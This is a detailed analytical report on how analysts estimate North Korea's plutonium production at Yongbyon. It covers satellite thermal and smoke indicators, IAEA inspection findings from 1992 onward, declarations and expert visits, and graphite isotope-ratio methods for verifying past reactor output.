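Satellites can also measure heat directly. Objects near room temperature radiate mostly at infrared wavelengths longer than 8 micrometres, and the atmosphere lets much of this radiation through between 8 and 14 micrometres. But these wavelengths are about 20 times longer than those of visible light, so a thermal camera needs a much larger aperture to resolve the same detail as a visible-light camera, and in practice its pixels are much coarser.

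If warm water fills only part of a pixel, the sensor averages it with its surroundings:

apparent temperature rise ≈ real rise × (warm area ÷ pixel area)

The table is for a patch of river 20 metres square that is 10 °C warmer than the surrounding water and land. It uses the pixel sizes and sensitivities that Zhang and von Hippel give for three civilian satellite sensors of the time.

| Sensor | Pixel width | Smallest detectable difference | Apparent rise from the patch |
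|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 5 | 120 m | 0.5–1 °C | 0.3 °C |
| Landsat 7 | 60 m | 0.5–1 °C | 1.1 °C |
| ASTER | 90 m | 0.2 °C | 0.5 °C |

Landsat 5 would miss the patch, and the other two would detect it, but none of them could distinguish it from a patch twice as large and 5 °C warmer. The newer Landsat 8 and 9 have the same problem because their thermal pixels are 100 metres wide. A thermal image therefore does not reliably give the temperature of a small discharge, let alone the reactor's power.

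Surface materials differ in how efficiently they radiate heat, which can cause errors in temperature readings. A 1.3 per cent difference in this efficiency makes two surfaces at the same temperature appear to differ by 1 °C. Wind cools warm surfaces and weakens the signal.

Thermal images have worked best on very large plants. Landsat 5 images of Chernobyl show the warm cooling pond on 22 April 1986 and how it had changed by 8 May, after the accident. The pond covered about 20 km² and served four reactors that each produced roughly 3,000 MW of heat. At the Savannah River Site in the United States, an aircraft recorded 4 km streams of hot water from two reactors that each produced more than 2,500 MW of heat. The 5 MWe reactor produces about a hundredth as much heat as one of these reactors.

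Even a clear thermal signal may not show which reactor produced it. At Ozersk in the Urals, Landsat 5 recorded a plume of warm water in a lake in 1987 and a larger, warmer one in 1993. By then all five of the site's plutonium reactors had reportedly shut down. Zhang and von Hippel attribute the later plume to reactors that made tritium. An analyst with only the two images might have concluded that plutonium production was rising.

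### Clouds, gaps and hidden discharge

Thick cloud blocks both visible light and thermal infrared. Bernstein (2001) found that for most of the year Landsat 5 images could very likely show that a large American enrichment plant was operating, but he limited this finding to clear weather. Summers at Yongbyon can be very wet, as the floods of July and August 2025 showed, and there is also no snow then for heat from the site to melt.

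Gaps between images matter more for counting the days a reactor ran than for detecting that it ran at all. A reactor needs at least several weeks to build up a useful concentration of plutonium, so an image every few days is enough to show that it ran. Short shutdowns are easier to miss. Each Landsat satellite passes over a place every 16 days, so even under clear skies it has about a one in five chance of passing during a three-day shutdown. An analyst with few images will tend to count shutdown days as operating days, and so overestimate how long the reactor ran.

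Long stops are easier to see, and they can indicate refuelling because unloading a full core takes time. According to SpaceWar's report on the IAEA's 2018 assessment, the reactor had made several short stops since December 2015, but none long enough to discharge the complete core. The stop of up to 26 days in 2023 did not end the sixth cycle either. The length of a stop therefore helps analysts judge when one core ends and the next begins, even though outside observers cannot see the fuel move. Plutonium production reactors change fuel more often than power reactors do, so Zhang and von Hippel argue that frequent stops at a supposed power reactor should raise suspicion.

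Zhang and von Hippel describe how an operator could hide a reactor's warm water by discharging it through a long pipe with many holes, laid in deep water, so that it mixes into the river and the surface is not detectably warmer. By the heat rule above, 20 MW would need about 24 m³ of river water a second to keep the rise to 0.2 °C, the limit for ASTER. They say many rivers could conceal a 30 MW reactor, which is enough to make one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. North Korea has not done this at Yongbyon, where the outflow is clearly visible, but the possibility weakens the claim that the list of reactors must be complete. A small hidden reactor is still unlikely, since it would also need a building, fuel and a power supply, but thermal images alone could not rule it out.

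### Smoke, ash and chemicals at the Radiochemical Laboratory

Reprocessing releases far less heat than a reactor, so analysts watch the plant's supplies. The Radiochemical Laboratory gets its steam from a coal-fired plant, and smoke from that plant's stack shows that it is burning coal. VERTIC, CNS and RUSI also look for ash building up in a holding pond next to the steam plant and for signs that workers have removed it. Ash remains after the smoke clears, so the pond can fill some of the gaps between images. Dissolving the fuel also releases volatile fission products into the air, but ordinary satellite images do not show them.

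Steam is an ambiguous sign because it has more than one use. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the operators need it early in a campaign to strip volatile fission products out of the process, and again after removing the plutonium, to reduce and solidify the waste. It can also be a sign of maintenance. In 2025, the IAEA mentioned occasional chemical deliveries as a further sign, which strengthens the case for reprocessing. But an outsider who does not know which chemicals arrived cannot rule out waste treatment from the deliveries alone.

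Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, made the same inference about a new Chinese plant in Gansu, taking periodic steam from equipment beside it as a sign that reprocessing had likely begun.

To judge whether North Korea is reprocessing spent fuel, the IAEA relies heavily on how long the steam plant runs. Dawn's *Renewed activity at North Korea nuclear reactor 'deeply troubling', IAEA says* reports that in 2021 the agency thought five months of operation suggested the reprocessing of a full core, whereas waste treatment or maintenance takes less time.

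| Steam plant or laboratory active | Approximate length | The IAEA's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Late April to early May 2018 | A few weeks at most | Too short for a full core |
| Mid-February to early July 2021 | 5 months | A full core |
| Late June to late August 2023, intermittently | 2 months | Waste treatment or maintenance |
| Late January to September 2025 | 8 months | A reprocessing campaign |

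The plant's capacity offers a rough check. VERTIC, CNS and RUSI give one estimate of 110 tonnes of uranium, apparently per year, and others of 220–250 tonnes. At 110 tonnes a year, reprocessing a 50-tonne core would take about five and a half months, close to the length of the 2021 campaign. At the higher rates it would take about two and a half months, uncomfortably close to the two months of 2023.

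The reactor's history is a better reason to accept the IAEA's account of 2023. By then the reactor had discharged five cores, and the laboratory had carried out five full reprocessing campaigns, in 2003, 2005, 2009, 2016 and 2021. The sixth core was still in the reactor, so unless the operators had kept back some spent fuel, no full core was left to reprocess. But there was waste to deal with. In March 2023, three months before the steam plant started, the IAEA saw that workers had removed the soil from a waste store north of the laboratory, exposing its tanks.

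The 2018 run is less clear. The three institutes count it as a shorter reprocessing campaign, although the fifth core was still in the reactor. If they are right, the laboratory may have been reprocessing leftover fuel, which would have yielded little plutonium compared with a full core.

The length of a reprocessing campaign does not show how much plutonium was separated, because that depends on what was in the fuel. The eight-month campaign in 2025 may not have yielded more than the five-month campaign in 2021. Some of the extra time may have been for treating waste at the end.

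### Scoring conflicting claims about dates

Observers often give different dates for the same event. When VERTIC, CNS and RUSI built their model of North Korea's plutonium, they collected claims from open sources and scored each one by how strongly it suggested that the reactor was running. A claim that the reactor was definitely running in a given month would score higher than a claim that it might have been. They plotted the scores on a timeline, marked the periods when they judged the reactor to be running, and entered those periods into the model. They did the same for reprocessing.

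This approach lets readers see where the sources disagree and which dates the model assumes. But the institutes do not explain in their text how they set the scale or how they chose a window when claims conflicted. Claims are also not always independent. Ten news stories that repeat one IAEA statement count as one piece of evidence. The model also treats the reactor as either on or off, so its result does not show the uncertainty about each window's dates.

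Running the model with both the earliest and the latest plausible dates would put the uncertainty about dates back into the plutonium estimate. For the 5 MWe reactor, this uncertainty would be small. An error of one month at an average of 20 MW changes the estimate by about half a kilogram, much less than the uncertainty over power in the sixth cycle.

The project's text is also out of date. It says there is no compelling evidence that the ELWR is operational, but the warm water observed in December 2023 is evidence that it is.

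### The record from August 2024 to November 2026

The sixth cycle of the 5 MWe reactor ended in August 2024. NK News reports that the IAEA saw the reactor resume operating in mid-October after a shutdown of about 60 days, which the agency considered long enough to refuel it and begin a new cycle. The reactor has apparently been in this seventh cycle ever since.

Reprocessing followed within a few months. The IAEA dates the start of the campaign to late January 2025, after a renovation of the steam plant the previous spring. In June, UN News (2025) reported the agency's view that reprocessing had likely resumed. The end of the campaign is less certain. 38 North saw that the smoke had stopped after June but could not date the change because the images were irregular. India Strategic (2026), citing the IAEA's March 2026 statement, reports that the agency observed operation until September.

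In September 2026 the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, listed the laboratory as still operating, citing the IAEA's latest report. If that report covered the twelve months since August 2025, the listing may refer only to the last weeks of the 2025 campaign. In late November and early December 2025, trucks were at the building that receives spent fuel, but this is weak evidence of a new campaign.

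The ELWR has had a much more broken record.

| Period | ELWR |
|---|---|
| Mid-October 2023 to mid-March 2024 | Almost continuous strong outflow; warm water by December |
| Mid-March to mid-April 2024 | Shut down for about 30 days |
| Mid-April to August 2024 | Intermittent operation |
| August 2024 to early August 2025 | Operating about 70 per cent of the time |
| 8 August to 13 November 2025 | No outflow visible |
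| 13–24 November 2025 | Outflow returns, then stops for several days |
| From 24 November 2025 | Steady outflow, with melted snow on 5 December |
| Before late April 2026 | A further shutdown |
| Since the end of April 2026 | Operating |

The IAEA's figure of 70 per cent amounts to about 255 days of operation. This is hard to reconcile with 38 North's account, which describes stoppages in September and October 2024 and again between November 2024 and April 2025. If the water had been off for all of those months, the reactor could not have run for more than about a third of the year. More likely, the water flowed intermittently and the two groups had images from different days. The IAEA's figure does not measure the reactor's power. The Institute for Science and International Security doubts that the reactor reached full power during those 255 days, but thinks it may still have made several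 kilograms of plutonium.

The ELWR's August 2025 shutdown lasted about 14 weeks, and the Institute raised the possibility that North Korea was replacing the fuel. Flooding could also explain the shutdown. Floods in July and August breached the dam that keeps the Kuryong River deep enough to cool both reactors, and workers began a temporary levee only in September. 38 North thought that the flooding had not interrupted operations, and the 5 MWe reactor does seem to have kept running. But the ELWR needs much more cooling water at full power, so low water could have stopped only that reactor. The images do not show which explanation is right, which matters because only refuelling would have put spent fuel into storage.

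Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, gave the latest account to its board on 18 November 2026. According to *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, he said that the 5 MWe reactor probably continues to operate in its seventh cycle and that the light-water reactor has been running since April. *UN Nuclear Watchdog Voices “Serious Concern” As North Korea Expands Uranium Enrichment* (Birchall, 2026) quotes him more fully as saying that the light-water reactor restarted at the end of April after a shutdown.

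By then the seventh cycle had lasted about 25 months, compared with 37 months for the sixth. The fuel in the 5 MWe reactor holds about 14 kg of plutonium if the reactor has averaged 20 MW since October 2024, or about 4 kg if it has averaged 6 MW.

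## Declarations, inspections and visits

No commercial high-resolution images exist from the 5 MWe reactor's first fifteen years, so outside analysts studying that period have to work from North Korea's declarations, inspectors' measurements from 1992, and what American officials disclosed of their intelligence.

### The 1992 declaration

North Korea gave the IAEA its initial report on 4 May 1992. A week later Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, toured the Yongbyon complex. Officials told his delegation that the Radiochemical Laboratory had separated about 100 g of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in the spring of 1990. During the visit, a North Korean official said publicly for the first time that the country had made plutonium. He called it part of a study of peaceful nuclear power, as the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea Says It Made Plutonium* reported.

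The more exact figure was 90 g. Albright reports that the declared rods contained about 130 g, of which the operators said they had lost 40 g in waste and equipment. A 30 per cent loss is high but possible in a plant's first run. He calculates that 130 g corresponds to about 450 kg of fuel, or 70 of the reactor's roughly 8,000 rods.

*Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (Christensen, Huber and Jaffke, 2013), a study of whether neutrino detectors could have settled the case, refers instead to a few hundred damaged rods. If 300 rods contained only 130 g, their burnup would have been about 80 MWd/t, roughly a quarter of what the IAEA's samples indicated.

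### What the samples showed

Inspectors collected samples of the separated plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handled freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States analysed the samples.

One analysis dated the plutonium. Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 13 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, after which it starts to build up again. The time since separation is therefore

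years since separation = ln(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241) ÷ 0.053

Plutonium separated in the spring of 1990 and analysed in the summer of 1992 would contain about 13 g of americium-241 for every 100 g of plutonium-241. The figure would be about 19 g if the plutonium had been separated a year earlier, and about 7 g if it had been separated a year later. The IAEA's measurements pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, not just in 1990.

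The operators had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which might have removed more of one element than the other and so distorted the dates. The IAEA therefore also tested nearby areas where the operators had never used solvents, and found the same type of inconsistency.

A second analysis compared the plutonium with the waste. The share of plutonium-240 rises with burnup, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should have the same isotope ratios, but the ratios in the samples differed. In its briefing to the UN Security Council, the IAEA (1993) inferred undeclared plutonium from the waste and undeclared waste from the plutonium. Blix compared the plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match". The samples also indicated a higher burnup than North Korea had claimed.

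North Korea replied that old waste from the 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials accepted that this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not those in the glove boxes.

### Grams or kilograms

The IAEA could show that the declaration was wrong but not by how much, because isotope ratios are the same in a gram of plutonium as in a kilogram. Its inspectors considered two explanations. If North Korea had reprocessed more fuel from its small research reactor than it had declared, the missing plutonium would be a few tens of grams at most. If it had reprocessed more fuel from the 5 MWe reactor, the amount could be several kilograms.

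The volume of waste could have settled the question. Blix said each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 m³ of waste, so the declared 90 g would have left about 18 m³, and 8 kg about 1,600 m³. A volume that large is much harder to hide than the plutonium itself.

American satellite photographs showed two places where such waste might be. One was a building about 150 metres east of the laboratory. Early photographs showed that it had two storeys, and showed trenches that suggested pipes from the laboratory. In later photographs, earth covered the lower storey. Inspectors had visited the building in September 1992, before they saw the photographs, and had noticed only one storey, which contained military equipment. The other place was an older waste site that workers had buried and planted with trees and shrubs.

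North Korea said both sites were military and refused to let the IAEA take samples. When the agency demanded a special inspection, its procedure for visiting undeclared places, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended the decision in June. In its 2022 report, the IAEA still listed the inconsistencies as unresolved.

An inspection of the building might not have been conclusive. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, told Christensen and colleagues that he did not believe the liquid high-level waste had gone there. If he is right, clean samples from the building would not have proved the declaration true.

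### How much plutonium the 1989 shutdown could have yielded

The 5 MWe reactor has to stop before its operators can unload fuel, and in 1989 it stopped for about 70 days. Les Aspin, as US defense secretary, said 100 days, but another American official later called that figure an order-of-magnitude estimate. North Korea said almost all of the first core had stayed in the reactor.

Albright estimated how much fuel the operators could have removed by comparing the reactor with the British Calder Hall reactors. A single unloading machine would have needed about 65 days to empty the core, and about 100 to 130 days to empty and refill it. In 70 days, one machine could have replaced between half and two-thirds of the fuel, and two machines could have replaced all of it. He therefore assumed that the operators removed 25 to 50 tonnes.

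The plutonium in the IAEA's samples was slightly more than 97.5 per cent plutonium-239, which corresponds to a burnup of 300–330 MWd/t and 0.27–0.30 kg of plutonium per tonne. From this he calculated that half a core contained 7 kg of plutonium and a full core 14 kg. After a 10 per cent loss in reprocessing, North Korea would have had 6 to 13 kg.

The upper end of this range is doubtful. To make 14 kg by 1989, the reactor would have had to average 55 per cent of full power from 1986, but American officials said it had run poorly for its first year and a half. One official put the average burnup of the whole core at only 200 MWd/t, which would mean about 10 kg in total. Fuel near the centre of a core gets several times the burnup of fuel at the edge, so the more heavily used half could have held 7 kg of that total. The estimate therefore differs by only about 3 kg depending on whether the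 operators had one machine or two.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2003) lists the estimates of several governments.

| Source | Plutonium from the 1989 shutdown |
|---|---|
| North Korea | 0.09 kg separated |
| US State Department | 6–8 kg |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | 8–9 kg |
| Albright | 7–14 kg in the fuel, 6–13 kg separated |
| Christensen and colleagues, upper limit | 8.8 kg in the fuel |
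| South Korean, Japanese and Russian analysts | up to 24 kg |

The figure of 24 kg is not credible for this core alone. By the production formula, producing that much would have taken about 1,070 days at 25 MWth, or more than 90 per cent of the time between January 1986 and the shutdown. The analysts may have counted other sources or assumed a more powerful reactor. Albright also warned that official estimates might be high, because no government wanted to underestimate the amount.

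The reactor's power after the shutdown can help show whether the operators replaced the core. According to Christensen and colleagues, North Korea's declared burnup figures imply an average of only about 8 MW between the shutdown and the first inspection. A fresh core would have needed about 18 MW to reach the same burnup. American officials said the reactor was running at 20–30 MW by 1990 or 1991, which fits a fresh core much better. But one of them said the intelligence agencies did not know the reactor's precise power in its first several years, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

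### The 1994 defuelling

In April 1994 North Korea shut down the reactor to unload it. The fuel in the core could have shown whether it had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed.

To settle this, the IAEA needed to know how burnup varied across the core, because a newer core that had run harder could have reached the same average. In an undisturbed core, burnup falls smoothly from the centre to the edge, while a rod replaced in 1989 would have a much lower burnup than its neighbours. If North Korea's account was true, the inspectors would have found a limited number of such rods. If the operators had replaced half the core, there would have been many more breaks in the pattern. North Korea itself said it had replaced some rods, so a smooth pattern would have suggested that all the fuel had gone in together, presumably in 1989.

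The IAEA wanted about 300 rods from known positions. Inspectors could have measured gamma rays from caesium-137, a fission product that accumulates with burnup. An expert at Los Alamos told Christensen and colleagues that the error would have been below 5 per cent with good calibration data.

The operators began unloading the fuel rods around 10 May, without the arrangements the IAEA had requested. They later let inspectors watch but not choose which rods to sample. North Korea offered samples from rods in the storage pond instead, and the agency refused because nobody would know where in the core those rods had been.

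North Korea had said unloading the fuel would take two months. Its crews worked around the clock with a new, faster machine that Western intelligence had not known about, and by 27 May almost half the fuel had been removed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994) reported Blix's warning that the chance to verify the fuel's history would be gone within days. On 2 June the IAEA declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed.

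An IAEA official said the new machine had arrived at the reactor only a few weeks earlier. If it was the second machine, the operators probably had just one in 1989, which would favour the lower half of Albright's range.

The IAEA had lost the record of each rod's position, but the rods survived, and inspectors monitored them until December 2002. Albright could still estimate that they contained 25 kg of plutonium, give or take 30 per cent. North Korea reprocessed the rods in 2003, but the reactor's graphite still preserves a record of its total plutonium production.

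### Plutonium from the IRT research reactor

North Korea told the IAEA that in 1975 it had separated a few grams of plutonium from fuel irradiated in the IRT, its Soviet-supplied research reactor. The separation took place two years before the reactor came under safeguards. Dreicer asked how much more plutonium the reactor could have made.

The IRT mostly used highly enriched fuel, which contains little uranium-238. To make much plutonium, the operators would have had to irradiate separate targets of natural uranium. Dreicer assumed that they always had enough fuel and targets, and used a yield of 0.3–0.4 g per megawatt-day, less than half that of the 5 MWe reactor. At the IRT's final power of 8 MW and its declared capacity factor of 22 per cent, this gives

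8 × 365 × 0.22 × 0.35 ≈ 225 g a year

The IRT had run at 2 and then 4 MW in earlier decades. Dreicer also considered cases in which the operators exceeded the declared power by half, or ran the reactor as intensively as a similar one in Minsk.

| Assumptions | Plutonium in irradiated material |
|---|---|
| Declared power, 22 per cent capacity factor, 1965–1977 only | 0.8 kg |
| Declared power, 22 per cent, 1965–1996 | 3.8 kg |
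| 50 per cent above declared power, 22 per cent, 1965–1996 | 5.8 kg |
| Declared power, 55 per cent, 1965–1996 | 9.7 kg |
| 50 per cent above declared power, 55 per cent, 1965–1996 | 14.6 kg |

Dreicer considered about 4 kg the realistic maximum. The IRT was under safeguards for 19 of the 31 years, but he argued that inspectors might have missed extra production because the IAEA's rules did not require a close analysis of reactors of 25 MW or less.

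Heinonen put the limit at 0.5 to 1 kg, using the IAEA's detailed data on the burnup of the IRT's fuel. His figure is more convincing because it accounts for how much the reactor was used, while Dreicer's assumes an unlimited supply of fuel and targets. Even 4 kg would not be enough for one weapon by Hecker's figure, and North Korea would still have had to separate the plutonium.

### Hecker's visits, 2004–2006

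Hecker travelled to North Korea in January 2004, August 2005 and November 2006 with John Lewis, a Stanford political scientist. They visited Yongbyon on the first trip and met its director, Ri, in Pyongyang on the other two.

In January 2004, Hecker saw the running reactor, the reprocessing plant and the empty pool that had held the 1994 fuel. The empty pool was consistent with North Korea's statement that it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods by the end of June 2003, but didn't prove it, because workers could have moved some of the rods elsewhere.

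His hosts also let him hold a sealed glass jar of what they said was plutonium metal. Even if it was plutonium, he could not tell its isotopic composition or age by holding the jar, so the metal could have come from the 2003 campaign or from one before 1992. An americium measurement like the IAEA's would have shown which.

Ri supplied many of the dates for the 2003–2005 core. He said the reactor had run at full power, and that reprocessing of the fuel began in late June 2005 and was almost finished by late August. In 26 months of uninterrupted full power, the reactor would have made almost 18 kg of plutonium, or about 15 kg after a 15 per cent loss in reprocessing. Hecker (2005), in *Technical summary of DPRK nuclear program*, instead used an American estimate of 10–14 kg, which allows for some time at lower power.

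His estimate for the whole stock can be compared with the one in *Estimates of North Korea's Possible Nuclear Stockpile* (Wolfsthal, 2005), published three months before the August 2005 visit.

| Source of the plutonium | Wolfsthal, May 2005 | Hecker, November 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Production before the 1992 inspections | 6–8 kg | about 8.4 kg, including the IRT |
| Fuel unloaded in 1994 | 25–30 kg | about 25 kg |
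| Fuel unloaded in 2005 | 12–19 kg | 10–14 kg |
| Total | 43–57 kg | 43 ± 10 kg |

Hecker's batches add up to 43–47 kg, so his central figure is at the low end of that range. Both authors included the disputed plutonium from 1989. It made up less than a fifth of Hecker's total and was smaller than his margin of error.

A year later Hecker (2006), in *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program*, estimated that North Korea had separated 40–50 kg of plutonium before its first nuclear test in October 2006 and had most likely used about 6 kg in that test. Ri told him that the test device contained plutonium metal of the kind Hecker had held in 2004.

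The visits left much unknown. In 2006 North Korea did not let the delegation meet the specialists who had designed and tested the device, and Ri said that radiation from waste treatment made it impossible to visit the reprocessing plant. Guests usually cannot weigh or sample anything, and those who saw the centrifuge hall in 2010 could not either. Visitors on a guided tour can establish that a plant exists and perhaps that it works, but not how much it has produced or whether there is another elsewhere.

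### The 2008 declaration

In 2008, during the Six-Party Talks, North Korea handed the United States roughly 18,000 pages of operating records from Yongbyon. It also declared that it had 30 kg of plutonium.

This was less than outside analysts expected. If North Korea had separated 40–50 kg before the 2006 test and used 6 kg in the test, 34–44 kg should have remained. The fuel from the 2005–2007 operating cycle does not affect the comparison because North Korea had not yet reprocessed it.

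Christensen and colleagues write that the 30 kg seems to corroborate the theory that North Korea unloaded a full core in 1989. A rough calculation does not clearly support their claim. It assumes 27.7 kg of plutonium in the 1994 fuel, 12.8 kg in the 2005 fuel and 8.8 kg in a full core unloaded in 1989, and subtracts 6 kg for the test.

| Losses in reprocessing | No large unloading in 1989 | Full core unloaded in 1989 |
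|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent for all fuel | 28 kg | 36 kg |
| 30 per cent for the 1994 fuel, 15 per cent for the rest | 24 kg | 32 kg |

The declared 30 kg is closer to the result without a large unloading in 1989 if losses were ordinary, but closer to the result with one if losses from the corroded 1994 fuel were heavy. The comparison also depends on what North Korea meant by 30 kg. If it meant all the plutonium it had ever separated, including what it used in the test, every figure in the table would be 6 kg higher, and the declaration would fit better with no large unloading.

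The operating records could in principle have narrowed the estimate more than the total could. Daily power readings would replace the capacity factors that outsiders have to assume, and an analyst could check the readings against fuel movements and the amounts of fuel the laboratory dissolved. But records can agree with one another and still be false, particularly if someone prepared them to match the 1992 declaration. In February 1993, North Korea had already given the IAEA some data on the reactor's operation, but the data had not explained the discrepancies.

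The inspectors at Yongbyon at that time were there only to monitor the shutdown, and the IAEA has never been able to verify that North Korea's declarations are correct and complete.

Published estimates of North Korea's plutonium remained wide. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy* (Niksch 2009) put production at 30–50 kg in March 2009. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Nikitin 2009) gave the same range for separated plutonium that December, and a later edition (Nikitin 2013) repeated it. The declared figure is at the bottom of this range, and analysts apparently treated it as a minimum rather than as a replacement for their own estimates.

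### Statements that inspectors could check

Some of Ri's statements from November 2006 were easier to check, because IAEA inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007. He had told Hecker that the Radiochemical Laboratory could turn plutonium into metal and cast it. The inspectors found a line installed there for this purpose.

Ri had also said that the fuel fabrication plant was in the last stages of refurbishment and would start making new rods in 2007. The inspectors found that most of the plant had deteriorated further and showed no signs of use since 2002. Ri had been right about the other plant but apparently much too optimistic about this one, so his accuracy on one subject was a poor guide to how reliable he would be on another.

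A declaration narrows an estimate when outsiders can compare it with physical evidence that the state has not had a chance to alter. Inspectors could check the statement about the metal line this way as soon as they entered the building. But nobody could weigh the plutonium or sample the waste to check the 30 kg declared in 2008, so the argument moved from the size of the stock to the reliability of the records.

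Even a false declaration can be useful if it leads to sampling. The 1992 figure of 90 g was almost certainly too low, but inspectors went into the Radiochemical Laboratory to check it and obtained isotope ratios there. Albright used those ratios to calculate the burnup of the early fuel. Without them, his estimate for 1989 would have had to rely on guesses about how well a new reactor had run.

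## Measuring past plutonium production on site

Nuclear archaeology means reconstructing past production from physical traces in reactors, waste or equipment. If North Korea admitted inspectors to Yongbyon, they could test a declaration against evidence that is much harder to falsify than operating records. They could drill into the 5 MWe reactor's graphite, sample reprocessing waste, and count the antineutrinos that a running reactor emits. Without access, researchers have had to rely almost entirely on simulations of Yongbyon.

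### From a graphite sample to a plutonium total

The graphite blocks around the fuel channels stay in place when the operators change the fuel, so neutrons from every load of fuel have passed through them. The total number of neutrons that have crossed a given area is called the fluence. Neutrons from the same source made the plutonium in the nearby fuel, so the fluence at a spot in the graphite indicates how much plutonium formed beside it.

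Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, proposed measuring the fluence from long-lived radioactive isotopes that neutrons create from impurities in the graphite. Only ten isotopes met his conditions, and he preferred calcium-41 and nickel-59. Fission products, for example, were unsuitable because they might have leaked from the fuel and contaminated the graphite. Carbon-14 is less suitable than it first seems because neutrons also make it from nitrogen, and 8 parts per million of nitrogen yield as much carbon-14 as the graphite's own carbon does.

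The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed the idea into the graphite isotope ratio method. *Feasibility of Isotopic Measurements* (2001) describes a first experiment on irradiated graphite, which the laboratory completed in 1994. The method compares two isotopes of the same impurity element. Analysts can assume that the two isotopes started in their natural proportions, so they do not need to know how much of the impurity the graphite originally contained.

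Natural boron contains about four atoms of boron-11 for every atom of boron-10. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons readily and boron-11 hardly at all, so the ratio rises with fluence:

boron-11 ÷ boron-10 ≈ 4.0 × e<sup>σ × fluence</sup>

Here σ is the cross-section of boron-10, a measure of how likely it is to absorb a neutron.

*Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK's Plutonium-Production Declaration* (Kang 2011) describes how inspectors could apply the method to the 5 MWe reactor. After choosing an element to measure, they would drill out graphite cylinders about 1 cm wide and 2 cm long. Automated machines that can do this are commercially available. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, would measure the isotope ratio in each sample. Analysts would use a simulated fuel channel to convert each ratio into the amount of plutonium made in the adjacent fuel. They would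 then fit a three-dimensional map to these local values and add up the plutonium over the whole core.

The inspectors would need samples from many places, because the fluence varies widely. In one column of graphite that Kang used, the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 fell to about 1 per cent of its natural value at mid-height, but only to about 20 per cent at the top and bottom. Heasler, Burr and colleagues fit the map by combining the plutonium distribution that a reactor model predicts with other mathematical shapes, so that the measurements can correct the prediction (*Estimation procedures and error analysis for inferring the total plutonium (Pu) produced*, 2006).

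The best test of the method was at Trawsfynydd Unit II, a British power reactor. In the *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate*, analysts at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory calculated the reactor's lifetime production without knowing what its operator had declared. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt consider this a successful demonstration, and Kang reports that tests on American production reactors at Hanford also gave accurate totals. The Trawsfynydd test shows the method works on real graphite, but that reactor was much larger than the one at Yongbyon. Titanium isotopes work well in reactors with high fluence, but boron is better when fluence is low.

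### Which isotopes to measure at Yongbyon

An isotope ratio is useful only if it is still changing noticeably with fluence when inspectors take their samples. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt express this as a sensitivity factor, the percentage change in the ratio for each 1 per cent change in fluence:

relative error in fluence = relative error in the ratio ÷ sensitivity factor

They simulated the reactor's operation up to 2018 and looked for ratios that would give the fluence to within 1 per cent if the laboratory measured them to within 0.1 per cent. Of the impurities known from other reactors' graphite, only boron, dysprosium and samarium had ratios that met this standard. The table shows how much a measurement error would change a plutonium total of 77 kg.

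| Error in the measured ratio | Boron-11/boron-10 | Dysprosium-163/dysprosium-164 | Samarium-147/samarium-148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.06 kg | 0.13 kg | 0.8 kg |
| 1 per cent | 0.6 kg | 1.0 kg | 5.6 kg |
| 2 per cent | 0.9 kg | 1.6 kg | 11 kg |

Boron is clearly the best choice. Samarium would help only if the laboratory's measurements were very precise, because a 1 per cent error amounts to more than one weapon's worth of plutonium.

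For boron, they also give a formula that inspectors could use for a first estimate. With rounded numbers, it is

plutonium (kg) ≈ 32 × ln(boron-11 ÷ boron-10) − 45

In the formula, the natural ratio of 4.0 gives approximately zero, and a ratio of 45 gives 77 kg. Graphite measurements could therefore help estimate production in the sixth operating cycle, which may have made about 5 to 20 kg. If the total before that cycle was 77 kg, an extra 6 kg would raise the ratio to about 55, and an extra 20 kg to about 85. A laboratory could easily tell these ratios apart. But the measurement gives only the total for all cycles, so any error in the assumed 77 kg would carry over into the estimate for the sixth.

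All of this assumes that the graphite has been in the reactor since 1986. If North Korea had replaced it, the new blocks would record only later production. The ratio of samarium-148 to samarium-149 would then be useful, because it changes quickly at first and levels off once the fluence reaches about a fifth of what the original graphite had received by 2018.

De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt also suggest monitoring future production with small metal tags, which inspectors would put in the fuel channels and collect every one to three years. Because the designers could choose the isotopes in the tags, a 2 per cent measurement error would change an estimate of 5.8 kg for a year's production by only 39 g. Nobody has yet designed such a tag in detail.

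### How much the graphite would narrow the estimate

The errors in the table come only from measuring isotopes and exclude errors in the reactor model, which are probably larger. Fetter expected an overall accuracy of about 10 per cent, even though isotope concentrations and cross-sections could be measured to within a few per cent. He assumed the state would provide details of the reactor's design and operation.

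A physical measurement accurate to 10 per cent would give a margin of about 8 kg on a total of 77 kg, not much smaller than the 9.9 kg that de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt derive from the reactor's history. But their margin depends on the operating history they assume. Published totals for production up to about 2020 range from 47 to 87 kg, including their margins, so the measurement would still rule out much of this range. An accuracy of 5 per cent would reduce the margin to about 4 kg, less than one weapon's worth by Hecker's figure.

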